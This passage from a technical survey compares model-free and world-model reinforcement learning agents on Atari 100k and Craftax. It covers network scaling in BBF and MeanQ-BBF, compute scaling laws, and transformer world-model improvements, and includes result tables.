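Model-free agents have also become more sample-efficient as their networks have grown. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), introduced in 2023, is a large descendant of DQN that reached superhuman performance on Atari 100k. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, list the techniques that make its large network usable. BBF trains often on its stored data, periodically resets part of the network and penalises large weights. It also changes the discount factor and the number of real rewards in each target as training proceeds.

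Feigenbaum and colleagues compared BBF with two larger versions on all 26 games, with five runs per game. One has wider layers. The other, MeanQ-BBF, trains five BBF networks and averages their value estimates. The scores are interquartile means (the average of the middle half of all runs), scaled so that 1 is human level.

| Agent | Parameters | Score | Computing time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
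| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with wider layers | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

The two large agents have similar numbers of parameters and the same real data, but one does worse than BBF and the other better. Extra capacity can therefore hurt a value network, as it can a dynamics model, and the effect depends on how the designer adds it. Feigenbaum and colleagues suspect that the wider network overfitted, but they didn't test this. MeanQ-BBF also drops two of BBF's stabilising techniques, so averaging isn't its only difference from BBF.

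BBF also learns dynamics, since one of its training objectives is to predict its own internal representation of future states. Like MR.Q, it uses these predictions only to shape its features, not to plan or practise. BBF thus shows that an agent can benefit from predicting the future without needing predictions good enough to practise in.

Two model-free methods from 2024, BRO and SimBa, also enlarged the value networks of SAC-based agents for simulated robots. Both rely on normalisation inside the network to keep training stable.

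In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) asked how a model-free agent should divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more experience. They used Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game with many levels. In Craftax, the best network size grew with the budget to the power 0.43, so with ten times the computation, the best network used about 2.7 times as much computation per frame and trained on about 3.7 times as many frames.

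Zheng and colleagues' largest Craftax agent earned 54.0% of the maximum reward, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier result, but needed 135 billion frames. They state that they aimed for efficient computation rather than efficient use of data. But a larger network sees fewer frames on the same compute budget, so where enlarging a small network improved the result, the larger network had learned more from less experience.

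Craftax had an exception to this pattern. A larger network did better than a smaller one at a low budget and a high budget, but worse at one budget in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents at that budget were switching from fighting enemies to entering the dungeon. An agent that is replacing one skill with another may need more experience rather than more capacity.

### A survival game with and without a world model

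Finding out what a world model adds requires comparing an agent that has one with an equally well-designed agent that doesn't. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on Craftax-classic, a fast near-copy of Crafter in which the agent sees only a small part of the world and earns rewards for 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and defeating enemies. The final agent earned 69.66% of the maximum reward after 1 million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human experts.

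An earlier version of the paper, whose best agent reached 67.4%, breaks the improvement into steps. Dedieu and colleagues first improved a model-free PPO agent. Simply enlarging its network made it worse, but a larger network with a small memory for past observations raised its reward from 47.4% to 55.5%. This was already slightly above DreamerV3's score, and training took only 15 minutes. They then added a world model based on a transformer and improved it in stages:

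| Agent | Parameters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Improved model-free agent | 55.6 million | 55.5% |
| World model, policy trained only in imagination | 60.0 million | 31.9% |
| Policy also trained on real experience | 60.0 million | 43.4% |
| Each image patch encoded separately | 56.6 million | 58.9% |
| Fixed dictionary of image patches | 58.5 million | 65.0% |
| All patches of the next image predicted together | 58.5 million | 67.4% |

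The first world-model agents did much worse than the model-free agent. The last three changes altered how the model represents and predicts images. An image in this game is a grid of 9 by 9 patches, and the model stores each new kind of patch in a dictionary. Stored entries never change, so the model doesn't have to relearn their meaning during training.

The final model also predicted the contents of the game more accurately throughout 20-step rollouts than the two earlier versions tested. Accuracy and rewards both improved while the number of parameters hardly changed. This is evidence that accuracy limits agents that practise in imagination, and that a designer can improve accuracy without a larger network.

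Of the 20 points between the older model-free agent and the final one, about eight came from the better model-free design and 12 from the world model. These figures belong to the earlier version, so they don't divide up the published 69.66%. Two other tests show how the model has to be used:

- Training the final agent's policy only in imagination lowered its reward to 55.0%, about the same as with no model.
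- Letting the policy practise in the model from the very beginning, instead of after 200,000 real steps, lowered it to 33.5%.

The first result means that the model helped by supplementing real experience, and the second that an immature model can do serious harm.

The final agent of the earlier version collected more reward than human experts but was less versatile. On the benchmark's separate score for succeeding at many different achievements, it reached 27.9%, while the experts reached 50.5%. On the original Crafter, Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, reported that their world-model agent surpassed human experts within 10 million steps, ten times the budget here. Their agent unlocked every achievement at least once.

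### More accurate models in 2026

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, made Dedieu and colleagues' model more accurate. The original model sometimes duplicates a creature or makes it disappear, because it generates each patch separately. For each patch, the new method, ITC, either copies a patch from the previous image or generates a new one. It can copy each old patch only once, so a cow that moves one square can't appear in two places.

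ITC also uses a better encoding of each patch's position in space and time. Together, the changes raised the share of next states that the model predicted exactly from 46.9% to 51.1%. Perfect accuracy is impossible, since some creatures move at random. The table compares the rewards with the same settings for both agents:

| Real steps | Dedieu and colleagues' agent | With ITC and the new encoding |
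|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 54.3% | 63.1% |
| 1 million | 68.6% | 72.5% |

The gain was more than twice as large at the smaller budget, where errors in the model are likely to matter more. At 1 million steps, the position encoding alone accounted for 3.3 of the 3.9 points.

Dedieu and colleagues' world-model agent reached a reward of 54.3% after 500,000 real steps, close to the 55.5% that their model-free agent reached after 1 million. The model therefore roughly halved the experience needed to reach that reward. This estimate combines experiments from two papers with different settings, so the true ratio could differ somewhat.

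On Atari 100k, the best recent agents that practise in a model and those that don't are much closer. Adding ITC to Simulus, another transformer world model, raised its interquartile mean from 0.99 to 1.09. MeanQ-BBF reached 0.96 without practising in a model. Each paper used its own training and evaluation procedures, and Feigenbaum and colleagues limited their agents to two updates per real step to save computation. BBF does best with eight, so MeanQ-BBF would probably also improve with more updates.

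A world model can also look far more sample-efficient than model-free learning, or no better, depending on which model-free agent it is compared with. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a score of 0.54 for DreamerV3, ahead of 0.41 for MR.Q and 0.35 for an improved Rainbow, but well below BBF's 0.84. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives DreamerV3 1.46 and Rainbow 0.61 at 2.5 million steps, but does not include BBF in the comparison.
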